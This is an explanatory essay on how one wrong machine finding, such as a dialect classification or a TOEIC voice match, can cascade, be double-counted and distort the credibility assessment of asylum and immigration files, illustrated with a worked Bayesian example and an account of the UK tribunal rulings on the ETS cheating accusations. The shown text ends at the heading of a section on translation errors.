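# How one AI error spreads through the credibility assessment of a whole case

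## How credibility is judged, and what one wrong finding does to it

Credibility assessment means judging whether to believe all or part of a person's account. Officials do this when they decide asylum claims, fraud allegations and security clearances, mostly from a file of interview notes, documents, expert reports and database search results. Software now produces or shapes some of this material by translating interviews, summarising transcripts, comparing voices and assigning accents to regions. A statement of fact that enters a case file this way is a machine finding.

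Machine findings are sometimes wrong. A mistake at an early step of a case that later steps build on is called an upstream error, and it can harm the assessment of other evidence. For example, an official who reads that an applicant's accent does not match the claimed home region may then interpret a hesitation at interview as evasion and a brother's letter as a fabrication. If enough doubts collect, the official records an adverse credibility finding, the formal conclusion that the applicant should not be believed. Even if the accent result is later withdrawn, the official may still give the letter less weight.

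No known study follows one AI error through real asylum files from start to finish. The available evidence comes from cases that exposed individual stages, experiments on people, and experiments on chains of language models. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing how officials judge credibility and how much a doubtful finding should affect their judgment.

### Why asylum claims come down to belief

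An asylum office has unusually little evidence to work with. People who flee rarely carry proof, and sending home for it can put relatives in danger. Persecutors try to leave no traces. Confidentiality rules generally bar the office from asking the government that the applicant fears. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) tells national case officers in its *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024) that many applicants submit no evidence except their own statements. The British Home Office (2023) tells its caseworkers that oral testimony is usually the most important evidence, and often the only substantive evidence about the individual.

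Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen argue in *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that credibility has an outsized influence on outcomes because outside evidence is scarce. They also argue that the field has no "ground truth" to measure performance against, so a refusal that rests on a wrong finding looks much like any other refusal.

Danish appeal decisions give some idea of how large that influence is. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), refugee-law experts labelled 273 decisions of the Refugee Appeals Board, which reconsiders every claim that the Danish Immigration Service rejects. A positive credibility assessment appeared in 80.6% of the decisions that reversed a refusal, and a negative one in 66.3% of those that upheld a refusal. In the remaining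 decisions, the board either made no such assessment or reached an outcome that conflicted with it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues put this remainder at 41.5%, but their own counts give about 30%. The correlation does not prove that disbelief drove the refusals, because the board could have written its reasons to fit the outcome.

Asylum law has traditionally set a lower standard of proof than criminal or civil law, because proof is scarce and a mistake can lead to someone's death. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An ordinary civil claim must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. An asylum claim needed only "a reasonable degree of likelihood", which the Court of Appeal has compared to a one in ten chance, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2022).

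Britain has since split the test. For claims made since 28 June 2022, when the relevant part of the Nationality and Borders Act took effect, officials decide on the balance of probabilities whether the applicant has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and whether the applicant does in fact fear persecution. The lower standard now applies only to what would happen on return. The tribunal explained how to apply the split nearly two years later, in a case called JCK, which Gherson's *The new split standard of proof in asylum cases* describes. Honkala (2025), in *Examining the Impact of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022*, criticises the Act for reversing well-established principles of refugee law. A machine finding about someone's accent, age or identity bears on the facts, which must now meet the higher standard.

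### What officials look at

The EUAA and the Home Office give officials nearly the same list of credibility indicators. Officials check whether the account is detailed and specific enough for someone who lived through the events, whether it is consistent from one telling to the next, and whether it is plausible. They also check it against the other evidence in the file and against country of origin information, the reports that asylum offices keep on conditions abroad. The Home Office warns caseworkers that an account can be credible without satisfying every indicator. It also forbids them to judge credibility by demeanour, such as whether the applicant cries or stays calm. The EUAA asks officers to consider what might have distorted the account or their assessment of it, including the applicant's trauma or poor memory, the officer's workload or bias, and the conditions of the interview.

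Most of these tests compare a statement with other information. Their basic weakness is that a true statement fails if it conflicts with false information, which an earlier error can introduce.

Accepting facts is separate from predicting danger. The EUAA divides the work into three steps. The officer gathers evidence and identifies the material facts, those on which the claim depends, then accepts or rejects each one, and finally uses the accepted facts to assess what would probably happen if the applicant went home. An official can therefore believe the applicant's whole account and still refuse the claim, because the events described do not show a future risk. Accepted facts can also support a claim in unexpected ways. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reproduce a Danish decision about a sixteen-year-old Somali citizen who had never been to Somalia and did not speak the language. The board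 accepted these facts and granted protection partly because of them, since a girl alone in a country where she knew nobody would risk inhuman treatment.

Because the assessment is divided into steps, a fact that narrowly fails at the second step contributes nothing at the third. British guidance cites Karanakaran, a Court of Appeal judgment from 2000 under which officials should not ignore uncertain facts and should give everything relevant the weight it deserves. But it also instructs caseworkers, under the 2022 Act, to accept only those elements that pass the balance of probabilities. Under that instruction, a machine finding that lowers the probability of a fact from 55% to 45% has the same effect as one that disproves it.

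Under EU law, one finding can also affect many facts through Article 4(5) of the Qualification Directive, which protects applicants who cannot document what they say. An officer should not reject an undocumented fact if the applicant meets all five conditions: they have made a genuine effort to support the claim, submitted everything available and explained the gaps, given a coherent and plausible account that does not run counter to other information, applied as early as possible, and established "general credibility". General credibility is roughly a cumulative record of the applicant's conduct, and the EUAA counts misleading information and forged documents against it. A false finding that an applicant lied about an accent or an identity could lead an officer to decide that general credibility has not been established, and the applicant would then lose the protection for every undocumented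 fact in the claim.

The Court of Justice of the European Union softened the rule in June 2023, holding that a false statement cannot by itself defeat an applicant's general credibility if the applicant explains and withdraws it at the first opportunity. This helps people who lied and then retracted the lie, but it is less clearly useful to someone whose words a program recorded wrongly, because that person has no lie to withdraw.

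In fraud and security cases, as in asylum cases, an official reads a file and decides whether to believe a person's explanation, but the rules on who must prove what are different. In a fraud case the authority makes the accusation and ordinarily has to prove it, and there are usually payslips or bank records to check the person's story against. The burden of proof also moves to the official in an asylum case if the Home Office alleges forgery. A security clearance is closer to the third step of an asylum claim, because it predicts conduct, but American adjudicators resolve doubt in favour of national security rather than the applicant.

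### How an error leaves its own place in the file

Five terms describe the routes:

- A cascade is the passing of one error from the step where it arose to later steps or other decision-makers.
- A snowball is a cascade in which each affected step adds an error of its own.
- Contamination is a change in how someone reads other evidence, caused by a finding that does not bear on that evidence.
- Anchoring is the pull of a first value or conclusion on later judgments, even when it deserves no weight.
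- Double counting means treating two items as separate support when one derives from the other.

In practice these effects mix. Suppose an interviewer sees the accent result, asks sharper questions because of it, gets muddled answers and records them as inconsistencies. The error has cascaded from the language report to the interview. It has also snowballed, because the file now contains inconsistencies that would not otherwise exist. If a second official cites those inconsistencies as confirmation of the accent result, that official is double counting.

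Under British asylum procedure, a refused applicant with significant new material can make a fresh claim. But Roberts (2024), then an intern at the University of London Refugee Law Clinic, writes that case law requires a negative credibility finding from the first application to carry over into any new one and any later appeal.

The terms "cascade" and "snowball" come from forensic science. *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) expresses them mathematically, using definitions from the psychologist Itiel Dror that are slightly narrower than those above. A cascade carries irrelevant information from one stage to another, and a snowball forms when different lines of evidence influence each other, as when a fingerprint examiner knows the DNA result. If the examiner lets that result influence the reading of an unclear print, and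 a jury then hears about the print and the DNA as two items, the DNA has counted twice. This can happen even if the examiner is honest and the DNA result is correct, and even though a DNA match does make a fingerprint match more likely.

Cuellar and colleagues also model contamination within a single item. In their toy simulation, two unrelated fingerprints share five features, but a quarter of one print is unreadable, so only three matches are visible. An examiner who unconsciously fills the gaps from the other print marks eight. An ambiguous answer in an interview transcript has similar gaps. Cuellar and colleagues conclude more broadly that small biases early in an analysis grow into large ones by the verdict. They base this on formulas and simulations, not observed trials, so it shows what can happen under stated assumptions but not how often it does.

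### An invented claim, with numbers

This kind of reasoning uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 means the evidence is three times as probable if the claim is true. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, puts the same comparison to judges as plain questions: how much would you expect to see this evidence if the hypothesis were true, how much if it were false, and which expectation is stronger?

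Bayes' rule combines the answers by multiplying the prior odds (the odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence) by the likelihood ratio of each independent item. The product is the odds after seeing the evidence.

In a hypothetical asylum claim, the applicant says that she comes from a certain region and that a militia persecuted her there. The official starts with an open mind, putting the odds that her claim is true at 1 to 1. Each item in the file has a ratio, which is how many times more likely the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. There are four items: a description of local events that matches country reports (2), a membership card (2), a medical report on a scar (3) and a letter from a cousin (1.5). Since 2 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, the odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

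Then a dialect-recognition program, a hypothetical example of the tools some asylum offices use, classifies her speech as not from the region. It gives that result for 15% of people who are from the region and 85% of people who are not. Her claim can be true only if she is from there, and for simplicity we assume that anyone making a false claim of this kind is from somewhere else. The likelihood ratio is then 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The table shows the outcome of several ways of handling this result.

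| How the official treats the dialect result | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet in the file | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Weighed properly | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Treated as infallible | 0 | 0% |
| Counted twice | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| Weighed once, with the other four items read down to neutral | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| Withdrawn, with the other four items still neutral | 1 to 1 | 50% |

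Weighed properly, the program's result lowers the probability that the applicant is from the region by 19 percentage points, to 76%. The program is therefore probably wrong about her. Despite its 85% success rate, there is only a 24% chance that it classified her correctly, because four other items in the file are evidence that she is from the region and so that the program made a mistake.

An official who treats the program's result as infallible skips a step, because the result supports the statement "she is not from there" only as far as the program is reliable. Hampson calls this link-skipping and gives the example of fibres at a burglary that match the defendant's hoodie. The match is evidence that the hoodie was there, but somebody else may have been wearing it.

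An official can easily count the same result twice by accident. The program's output might appear in a language report and again in a case summary that draws on the report, without a note that both passages report the same result. The official then multiplies the odds by 0.18 a second time, and the claim's probability drops from 76% to 36%.

Reading down is subtler and, in this example, worse. The official sees the dialect result, concludes that the applicant is probably lying, and looks at the other evidence in that light. Membership cards are easy to forge, scars have many causes, and a cousin would say anything. Each remark is reasonable, and each moves a ratio towards 1, but the ratios had already taken these remarks into account. The medical report's ratio of 3 came from comparing truthful applicants with lying ones, so the chance that a liar would have such a scar is already in the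 denominator. An official who now marks the report down because the applicant may be lying counts the same suspicion against her twice, once through the 0.18 and again through the scar. With all four items at neutral, the claim stands at 15%, the same as with the dialect result alone. The rest of the file no longer affects the outcome, yet the official believes that the whole file supports the refusal.

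The last row shows what happens when someone discovers that the program was unreliable and strikes out its result. The 0.18 disappears, but the card, the scar, the letter and the description of local events are still rated neutral, so the claim comes back only to 50%. To return it to 95%, someone would have to reopen those four items and rate them again, and nothing in the items themselves would suggest that they need re-rating.

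Few officials would go as far as treating the other evidence as neutral, but a milder shift also does damage. If the official reduces each ratio to its square root, so that the medical report falls from 3 to 1.7 and the card from 2 to 1.4, the claim's probability drops to 43%, and withdrawing the dialect result brings it back only to 81%. Experiments would be needed to show how far real people shift their reading in this way.

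The standard of proof affects which of these mistakes decide the case. On the balance of probabilities, the claim succeeds at 76% and fails at 43%, 36% and 15%. Strictly, it also fails at 50%, because it must be more likely than not. If a one in ten chance were enough, the claim would fail only if officials treated the program as infallible. Officials do not compute percentages, and the Court of Appeal used one in ten as a comparison, not a formula. Still, the higher British standard for facts does seem to leave less room for misreading a finding.

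The model's results depend on its assumptions. If half of the people who make false claims came from the region, the dialect result would be weaker evidence, and the properly weighed probability that the claim is true would be 84%. Starting from more sceptical odds of 1 to 4 would put it at 44%, and the applicant would lose on the balance of probabilities even though nobody had made a mistake. The model also assumes that the four items are independent once one knows whether the claim is true, so that learning about the card gives no further information about the scar. It assumes too that the program's error rates are known and hold for this speaker and this recording.

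Hampson repeats lawyers' old objection to this kind of exercise, which is to ask where the numbers come from. The objection is especially strong in asylum work, where nobody learns which refusals were wrong. Hampson responds with a checklist for judges that keeps the questions and drops the figures, though it has not yet been tested empirically. The comparison between the rows depends less on precise numbers than the result in each row does. As long as the other items favour the claim and the machine finding counts against it, double counting and reading down will always leave the claim rated lower than proper weighing would. Withdrawing the finding will not by itself undo the reading down.

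### The argument for reading the file as a whole

The law requires officials to assess each item of evidence alongside the others, with good reason. The Home Office tells caseworkers to consider all the evidence "in the round" and quotes a 2005 decision in which the tribunal said that some evidence may cast doubt on other parts. The weight of adverse evidence elsewhere may lead caseworkers to reject a fact that would be credible in isolation. They may also accept one that at first looked unlikely.

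Some facts also depend on each other. If an applicant was never politically active, their account of being arrested for political activity is less credible, and the rules of probability allow an official to take that into account. The guidance adds that rejecting one fact does not automatically mean rejecting others. For example, someone who was not tortured may still have been an activist.

Some theorists also argue that fact-finders should compare whole stories, asking which one explains the evidence, is internally consistent, agrees with what is known about the world and has no missing parts. *Coherence and probability in legal evidence* (Dahlman and Mackor, 2019), written by one scholar from the probabilistic camp and one from the story camp, examines whether the two approaches conflict. Its findings support the view that coherence translates into probability without loss. Dahlman concludes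 that the language of probability is better because it is more precise, but Mackor does not think this follows. Unlike its rivals, the story approach stays close to how people already reason, which is an advantage because judges will actually use it.

Dahlman's point about precision is persuasive for doubtful machine findings, though. Coherence is symmetrical in the philosopher Paul Thagard's account, the best-developed one that Dahlman and Mackor discuss. An accent result and a membership card may clash, but the clash alone does not show which to reject. Thagard resolves such conflicts partly by giving reports of observations some acceptability of their own. A machine finding written into a file as a plain observation would receive that extra acceptability, although it is an inference with an error rate. The legal psychologist Peter van Koppen, whose theory Dahlman and Mackor also describe,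 recommends building rival stories and looking for facts that fit one and not the other. That would help, provided that one of the stories is that the program made an error.

Lies are the hardest case for anyone who wants to judge each piece of evidence separately. A person who lies about one thing is, on the whole, more likely to be lying about another, so a proven lie on a side matter does bear on honesty. How much it does again depends on how often people with true claims tell such a lie, compared with people with false claims. In the earlier hypothetical case, the odds that the claim was true were 18 to 1 before the dialect result. If 20% of people with true claims lie about their travel route, perhaps to protect a smuggler or a relative, and 40% of people with false claims do, then a proven lie about the route halves those odds to 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance that the claim is true.

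Now suppose a program with the same error rates as before has flagged a possible lie, but nobody has proved it. Counting false alarms, the program will flag 29% of people with true claims and 43% of people with false ones. The ratio is 0.67, which leaves the claim 92% likely to be true. A program no better than a coin toss would have a ratio of 1, so its flags should change nothing. A finding about a side matter can justify doubt about the rest of the claim, but only in proportion to the probability that the finding is right.

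Defenders of holistic judgment can fairly object that the example assumed its four items were independent, when real items often are not. If the card, the letter and the account of the scar all reached the file through the applicant, a well-founded doubt about her honesty weakens all three together, and an official who ignored the connection would overrate the file. The official should make one adjustment for the group, based on how reliable the finding is, and should not count the same doubt again as a separate point against the applicant.

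The EUAA offers a rougher safeguard that needs no numbers. Findings central to a fact outweigh findings about its minor details, and doubt about what an applicant says is not enough to disqualify a document. Its guide gives the example of an applicant who describes her own country vaguely, contradicts the country reports, and cannot explain why when asked. After the interview she submits a reliable passport, so the officer can accept her nationality despite her answers. She answered poorly because women of her social class spend most of their lives indoors and learn little of the world outside. The officer did not know this, and the applicant had thought it too obvious to mention.

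## Voice matching and the British English-test cheating accusations

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of organised cheating at two English test centres in Britain. Many foreign students needed an English certificate for their visas, and the centres sold guaranteed passes. Staff read out the answers to multiple-choice papers and brought in fluent speakers, known as proxies, to take the candidates' places at the computers for the speaking test.

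The exam was TOEIC, the Test of English for International Communication, which the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran in Britain under a Home Office licence. At the Home Office's request, ETS checked its recordings with voice recognition software to find out who had cheated. The results entered tens of thousands of immigration files, and in 2025 judges were still deciding how much such a result proves. Most of the accused were students, not refugees, but their cases went to the same tribunals that hear asylum appeals.

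### How ETS looked for repeated voices

A professional proxy sits many tests under many names, so ETS searched for the same voice on recordings attributed to different candidates. It did not compare the recordings with the candidates' own voices, so a match meant that one voice appeared under at least two names but did not by itself identify the speaker.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of the numbers in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). Between 2011 and 2014, people took 66,471 of these tests, 58,458 of them in Britain. The software flagged 88% of all 66,471. Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. Finally, ETS reviewed the results at each test centre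 and reclassified some to match the pattern at that centre.

| Class | British tests | What it meant | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | ETS saw clear evidence of a proxy | Cancelled the visa and allowed no retest |
| Questionable | 22,476 | ETS had doubts about the match, or about the centre | Required a new test and an interview before any extension |
| Released | 2,222 | ETS accepted the result | Nothing |

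The APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs who took up the students' cause, gives slightly different figures of 33,725 students accused of cheating and 22,694 with questionable results. These are probably counts of tests rather than students, because a Home Office analyst later told the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals on points of law, that ETS had investigated tests and that one candidate might have taken several.

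Under the review by test centre, a candidate's test could become questionable because many others at the same centre were invalid. The National Audit Office's comparison of the lists also suggests that ETS declared 462 more tests invalid than its listeners had confirmed. If other results at the same centre explain those extra invalid tests, ETS accused some people of using a proxy without a confirmed match. The extra tests would make up a little over 1% of all invalid results, about the same as the error rate the Home Office later relied on for the whole voice-matching process.

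### From a test result to a judgment of character

The Home Office treated an invalid result as proof of deception. It cancelled the person's visa, refused any pending application and sent a letter telling them to leave the country. Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014 to learn about the method, but none had expertise in voice recognition, and the Home Office commissioned no expert report until 2016. The APPG on TOEIC found that the Home Office had consulted experts at a confidential meeting in August 2014. The experts asked for technical details of the ETS process, but one said he never received them.

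By March 2019 at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left Britain, according to the National Audit Office. Officials had removed 2,468 of them by force. Some of the others may have left for unrelated reasons.

The difference between "invalid" and "questionable" may have been lost when the Home Office notified colleges. Joy Elliott-Bowman, who dealt with the affair for the National Union of Students, told the MPs that the Home Office sent colleges a single list that did not separate the two classes. According to the MPs, most colleges feared for their licences and withdrew every student on the list. The Home Office has insisted that it took no action against students with questionable results without first offering them a new test.

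One case in the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) shows how a match between voice recordings could lead to a judgment of someone's character. DK, an Indian student, extended his visa with a certificate from a test in July 2013. ETS declared the result invalid, and the Home Office cut his permission to stay by more than a year. It then refused his further applications as a student. In 2017 he applied again, this time on the basis of his family life with his partner. The Home Office refused because, it said, his part in the fraud had shown "a flagrant disregard for the public interest" and made his presence in Britain undesirable.

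Caseworkers still follow this sequence under the Home Office's instructions for these cases, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026). Evidence of deception in the test counts against good character when someone applies for citizenship. Someone a tribunal found to have cheated goes onto the ten-year route, a slower path to permanent residence, even if they meet every other requirement. Caseworkers may also certify that person's human rights claim as clearly unfounded, which removes the right to appeal from inside Britain.

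### What a second judge inherits

Once a tribunal has decided that someone cheated, a later tribunal starts from that finding. The rule comes from Devaseelan, a 2002 decision about a Sri Lankan man who lost an asylum appeal and then brought a second appeal on human rights grounds. This rule explains why adverse credibility findings carry over, as Roberts described.

Under Devaseelan, the second judge starts from the first judge's findings, which count as the authoritative assessment of the appellant's position on the date of the first decision. The second judge can also consider later events, and older facts that had no bearing on the first appeal. But the second judge should treat personal evidence with great caution if the appellant could have produced it the first time and did not. If the appellant relies on the same facts and evidence as before, the second judge should regard the matter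 as settled.

The main exception is for people who had a very good reason for not producing the evidence earlier, because the judge then has much less cause to be suspicious of it. The Court of Appeal has also stressed that the starting point does not bind the second judge, who must still decide the case independently. A finding that someone took the test honestly is likewise the starting point if the Home Office accuses them again.

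The exception could matter a great deal in these cases because ETS did not release its recordings at first. Someone who lost an early appeal without hearing the recording has a good explanation for submitting it late. But the recording may not help if the voice on it belongs to somebody else.

Devaseelan protects only judges' findings, so an accusation that no tribunal has examined should not have that protection. The Home Office tells caseworkers not to certify a claim on the basis of such an accusation, but it does tell them to maintain a finding of deception after an unsuccessful judicial review. An unsuccessful judicial review supports the finding less securely than a failed appeal, because judicial review ordinarily tests whether a decision was lawful and may leave open whether the person cheated.

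### Three rulings on the same method

The tribunals first examined the evidence closely in *SM and Qadir*, decided in 2016. They had to distinguish the evidential burden, which is to produce enough evidence to call for an answer, from the legal burden, which is to prove the allegation. Here that meant showing that deception was more likely than not. The Home Office met the evidential burden but not the legal one.

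The two appellants in *SM and Qadir* won. According to a barristers' summary, *Lead ETS/TOEIC deception appeals allowed in the Upper Tribunal*, the judges noted that the two main Home Office witnesses had no expertise in voice recognition and that ETS had supplied no evidence of its own. The Home Office did not challenge the criticism made by the students' expert, Philip Harrison. The judges also found both appellants truthful.

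In Ahsan (2017), the Court of Appeal decided that accused people could not fairly defend themselves from abroad, because they needed to give oral evidence (Garden Court Chambers, *Migrants accused of cheating in English language test have in-country right*). The court also agreed that every accusation depends on its own facts. In a later case, the Upper Tribunal (2020) recorded that this is true even if the test took place at an established "fraud factory" and the recording contains someone else's voice.

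In *DK and RK*, the Upper Tribunal expressly rejected the earlier view that the Home Office had only narrowly met its evidential burden. By then the Home Office had expert evidence, its own analysts' testimony and material from criminal trials. The tribunal concluded that this evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove deception unless the accused person gave a credible answer or something undermined it in the individual case.

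Despite the different outcomes in 2016 and 2022, the judges in both cases agreed that an appellant has to answer an invalid test result, and that the Home Office has to prove dishonesty. They disagreed about how strong the answer must be. The appellants' credibility also differed, since the tribunal believed SM and Qadir in 2016 and disbelieved DK and RK in 2022.

### How general evidence moved the starting point

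Much of the Upper Tribunal's 2022 decision concerns what a judge should think before looking at the evidence about an individual. The Tribunal reasoned that a judge who knew none of the background would need a lot of persuading that licensed test centres were manufacturing certificates. After the undercover footage and the criminal convictions, nobody could start from that disbelief. The allegation against one candidate became an allegation that they were among the thousands who had certainly cheated.

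This reasoning is sound, and it raises the prior in the earlier odds calculation by an amount that depends on the centre. Suppose the process marks 90% of proxy tests and 1% of honest tests as invalid. About one invalid result in 800 would be wrong at a centre where nine in ten candidates used proxies, compared with about one in six at a centre where only one in twenty did.

For the two centres in the case, Universal Training Centre and New London College, the general evidence was very strong. Juries had convicted people who ran the frauds. Police and prosecutors had a spreadsheet from Universal Training Centre that listed a second name, apparently the proxy's, in brackets beside 145 of 795 candidates, and an undercover reporter had heard that every candidate there had a proxy. The owner of New London College kept a similar schedule of substitutes. But test centres varied widely. The National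 Audit Office counted 26 where more than 60% of results were invalid and 33 where none were. A judge who applies the language of *DK and RK* to a centre with few invalid results would be assuming a likelihood of fraud based on other centres.

Some of the background evidence also comes from the voice matching. The Home Office's barrister told DK that 20 of the 27 people at his first test session had used proxies, and the tribunal did not believe that he could have noticed nothing. If the figure of 20 came from the ETS analysis, as seems likely, the same method was used to accuse DK and helped to discredit his defence, which is partial double counting. The footage and the seized records provided independent support, so the argument was not circular.

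*DK and RK* has become a starting point for later cases, and the Home Office tells caseworkers that another tribunal would need substantial fresh evidence to overturn it. A finding carried forward under *Devaseelan* stays within one person's file, but a ruling about the method applies to everyone whose file contains the method's output, so any mistake in the ruling would affect many cases at once.

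### Whose voice, and whose recording

An honest candidate could receive an invalid result in two main ways. The listeners might mistake two similar voices for one, which is a false positive, or the recording might contain a proxy's voice but carry the wrong candidate's name. Lawyers call the second problem a failure in the chain of custody, the record that connects a piece of evidence to its origin.

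The Upper Tribunal accepted that the false-positive rate might be 1%, or possibly 3%, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure. It added that ETS had no known motive to exaggerate fraud in its own exam. The rate hardly affected the two appellants, because both had obtained their recordings and agreed that the voices were not theirs. Their defence had to be that the recordings were not of their tests.

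If the voice on a recording is not the candidate's, the candidate may have hired a proxy, or someone may have attached the wrong file to an honest candidate's record. The mismatch rules out only the possibility that the software confused the candidate's own voice with another person's. Peter French, a voice expert who advised the Home Office, told the APPG on TOEIC that at least eight of the ten recordings he had compared for court cases did not match the student. Lawyers for the students considered this a sign of muddled records, while the Home Office could reasonably see it as a sign of cheating.

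To choose between those explanations, the tribunal asked how a mix-up could have happened. The digital forensics expert Peter Sommer pointed out that ETS had converted the recordings between file formats and that the new files lacked the data linking them to the originals. But he could not identify an actual error and thought accidental ones very unlikely. The tribunal also considered that ETS, which administered 50 million tests a year worldwide, could hardly have kept that business if it regularly mixed up its candidates.

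The judges thought a deliberate swap was even less likely. Someone would have had to replace a genuine recording with a proxy's, without payment from the candidate who benefited. Test centres had no reason to do this, because a candidate who failed would pay to sit the test again. And if the proxy had taken over during the test, the candidate would have seen it.

This argument is strong against elaborate tampering after the test, but weaker against a centre that routinely used proxies for a whole session. The barrister Patrick Lewis suggested to the MPs that some centres had replaced every recording from a session, including those of people who had not paid to cheat. Evidence from the New London College trial, which the tribunal quoted, gives some support to the idea that not every candidate was willing. Bernita Basnet, who spoke good English, testified that a woman sat down beside her and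 insisted on doing her test despite her protests. Basnet knew about the proxy, which fits the tribunal's view that candidates would notice, but her recording would still have contained the voice of someone she had not asked to take the test.

The two sides were also not equally able to look for errors. The tribunal gave little weight to possibilities that nobody had shown to be real, as courts normally do with speculation, but the accused had trouble getting the material that might have revealed a mistake. Several witnesses told the MPs that ETS released only six of the nine answers in a speaking test, and the clips had no time or date data. One student had bank records placing him in London on the day the Home Office said he took the test in Leicester. Officials told him that this did not prove his innocence, since he could have used a proxy.

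The individual's own account still mattered. The tribunal thought a bare assertion of honesty would very rarely be enough, but a credible and sufficiently detailed account might be. DK's account was neither, as he was vague about why he had travelled from south-east London to Watford for a test and remembered only ten or twelve people in a session of 27, though he was recalling this eight years later.

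The evidence against RK was much stronger, and most of it did not involve voices. Her speaking score in May 2012 was too low for her visa application. The Home Office then received a better result from June in her name. She denied taking a second test or submitting its result, so her account could be true only if an unknown person had learned that she needed a higher score, obtained one and submitted it for her.

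### Why nobody can state the error rate

ETS ran no pilot and used no control group for this exam. It never tested the process on a set of TOEIC recordings in which the proxies were already known, so every estimate since has had to rely on figures from elsewhere.

The National Union of Students' expert suggested in 2015 that software of this kind might be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. If both worst cases applied and the mistakes were independent, 6% of the invalid results, or about 2,000, would be wrong. The Home Office's expert reported in 2016 that the rate would be well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on another ETS exam and reasoned that the listeners had removed most of the mistakes, since they had rejected 42% of the software's matches.

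That 42% suggests that the listeners did not simply approve whatever the software proposed, and many of the matches they rejected may have been real. But such frequent disagreement may also mean that the software was performing worse than it had in the pilot. According to the National Audit Office, neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were, and neither could listen to many recordings. Later accounts differ on who made the low estimate. The APPG attributes it to French, while the Upper Tribunal attributes the 1% to Harrison and the 3% to French.

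At a 1% error rate, about 340 of the results marked invalid would be wrong, and at 3% about 1,000 would be. Neither number includes recordings attached to the wrong person. French told the APPG on TOEIC that his estimate held only if the results ETS had supplied were correct, and that even at a 1% error rate, a result could not establish that a particular individual had cheated.

Other evidence gives some reason to trust the voice matching. Random errors should have occurred at honest centres too, yet 33 of the 96 centres had no invalid results. However, some may have run few tests, and ETS might have removed isolated matches when it adjusted results to the local pattern. The scores also look suspicious, since about 92% of the invalid speaking tests had marks typical of fluent speakers, compared with 28% of the tests ETS released. The National Audit Office took this as evidence of large-scale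 cheating, although the Upper Tribunal doubted the Home Office's comparison with marks in another company's exam.

The same data contain results that are hard to explain by cheating. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the supposed proxy scored below the level required for study. The lists also described some 6,000 people as British nationals, but the Home Office could not confirm that any of them were British citizens. This error about nationality is a reason for caution about the records, though it does not show that the voice matches were wrong.

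Appeal results cannot settle the matter. Accused people won 3,714 appeals, 40% of those that judges heard and decided, but many won because of their family life in Britain. The Home Office's analysis of why it lost covers only appeals up to September 2016. Judges accepted that the person had taken the test legitimately in 17% of those 385 appeals, and found cheating unproved in another 57%. These figures leave out the thousands of accused people who did not stay and bring an appeal.

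The National Audit Office concluded that cheating was widespread, but also that the Home Office had risked labelling innocent people as cheats and removing them without an adequate chance to clear their names. The MPs went further and called the evidence unsafe. When DK and RK tried to rely on the MPs' report, the Upper Tribunal excluded it because of parliamentary privilege, the rule that protects Parliament's proceedings from examination in court. The tribunal admitted only the transcript of what the three technical experts had told the group, and found that it did not substantially weaken the Home Office's case.

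### Appeals since the 2022 ruling

An invalid result still does not guarantee that the Home Office will win. The Upper Tribunal (2023) upheld a decision in favour of Rasul Igamberdiev, an Uzbek student who had taken his test at New London College after treatment for leukaemia. He admitted that the voice on the recording was not his, but the first judge believed him, citing his studies in English, his good character and his detailed memory of the day. The judge also doubted that criminals always need a reward to act, and thought that a corrupt centre might routinely use a proxy without the candidate's knowledge. The Home Office's records also attributed a second test to Igamberdiev, but there was no other evidence that he had sat a test on that date.

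Abhishek Korgaonkar won in similar circumstances in 2025, but without a recording. He had taken the disputed test in 2013 and passed another, uncontested English-speaking test the following year. ETS told him it could not supply a copy of a recording more than two years old. He described his journey to the centre, the room and some of the questions, and the first judge found him convincing after long cross-examination.

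The Home Office appealed, arguing that these details showed only that Korgaonkar was at a centre where a proxy could have taken the test for him. The Upper Tribunal (2025) dismissed the appeal. The first judge had given the invalid result significant weight, recognised that it was not conclusive, and was entitled to find that Korgaonkar had answered it. Without the recording, Korgaonkar could not be expected to explain whether the software had misheard him or someone had mislabelled the file.

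In both cases the Upper Tribunal asked only whether the first judge had made a legal error and did not reconsider whether the voice matching was reliable, so neither decision weakens *DK and RK*. The Court of Appeal held in Ram (2023) that consistent and apparently sincere oral evidence is not enough if a judge views it in isolation. In Varkey and Joseph (2024), the Upper Tribunal again found the ETS evidence strong. Lawyers had compared the affair with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to many branch managers being wrongly convicted, but the judges saw no evidence of similar faults at ETS.

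The Home Office based the instructions it reissued in April 2026 on those rulings. Someone who wins only on human rights grounds receives 30 months' permission to stay. If a tribunal clears someone already in Britain of cheating and they meet the other requirements, they ordinarily receive six months to make a new application or leave. People who win on both grounds and qualify for permanent residence can receive it directly. Others who are cleared do not get back the years of study or work they lost while the accusation stood.

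## Translation errors that turn into inconsistencies

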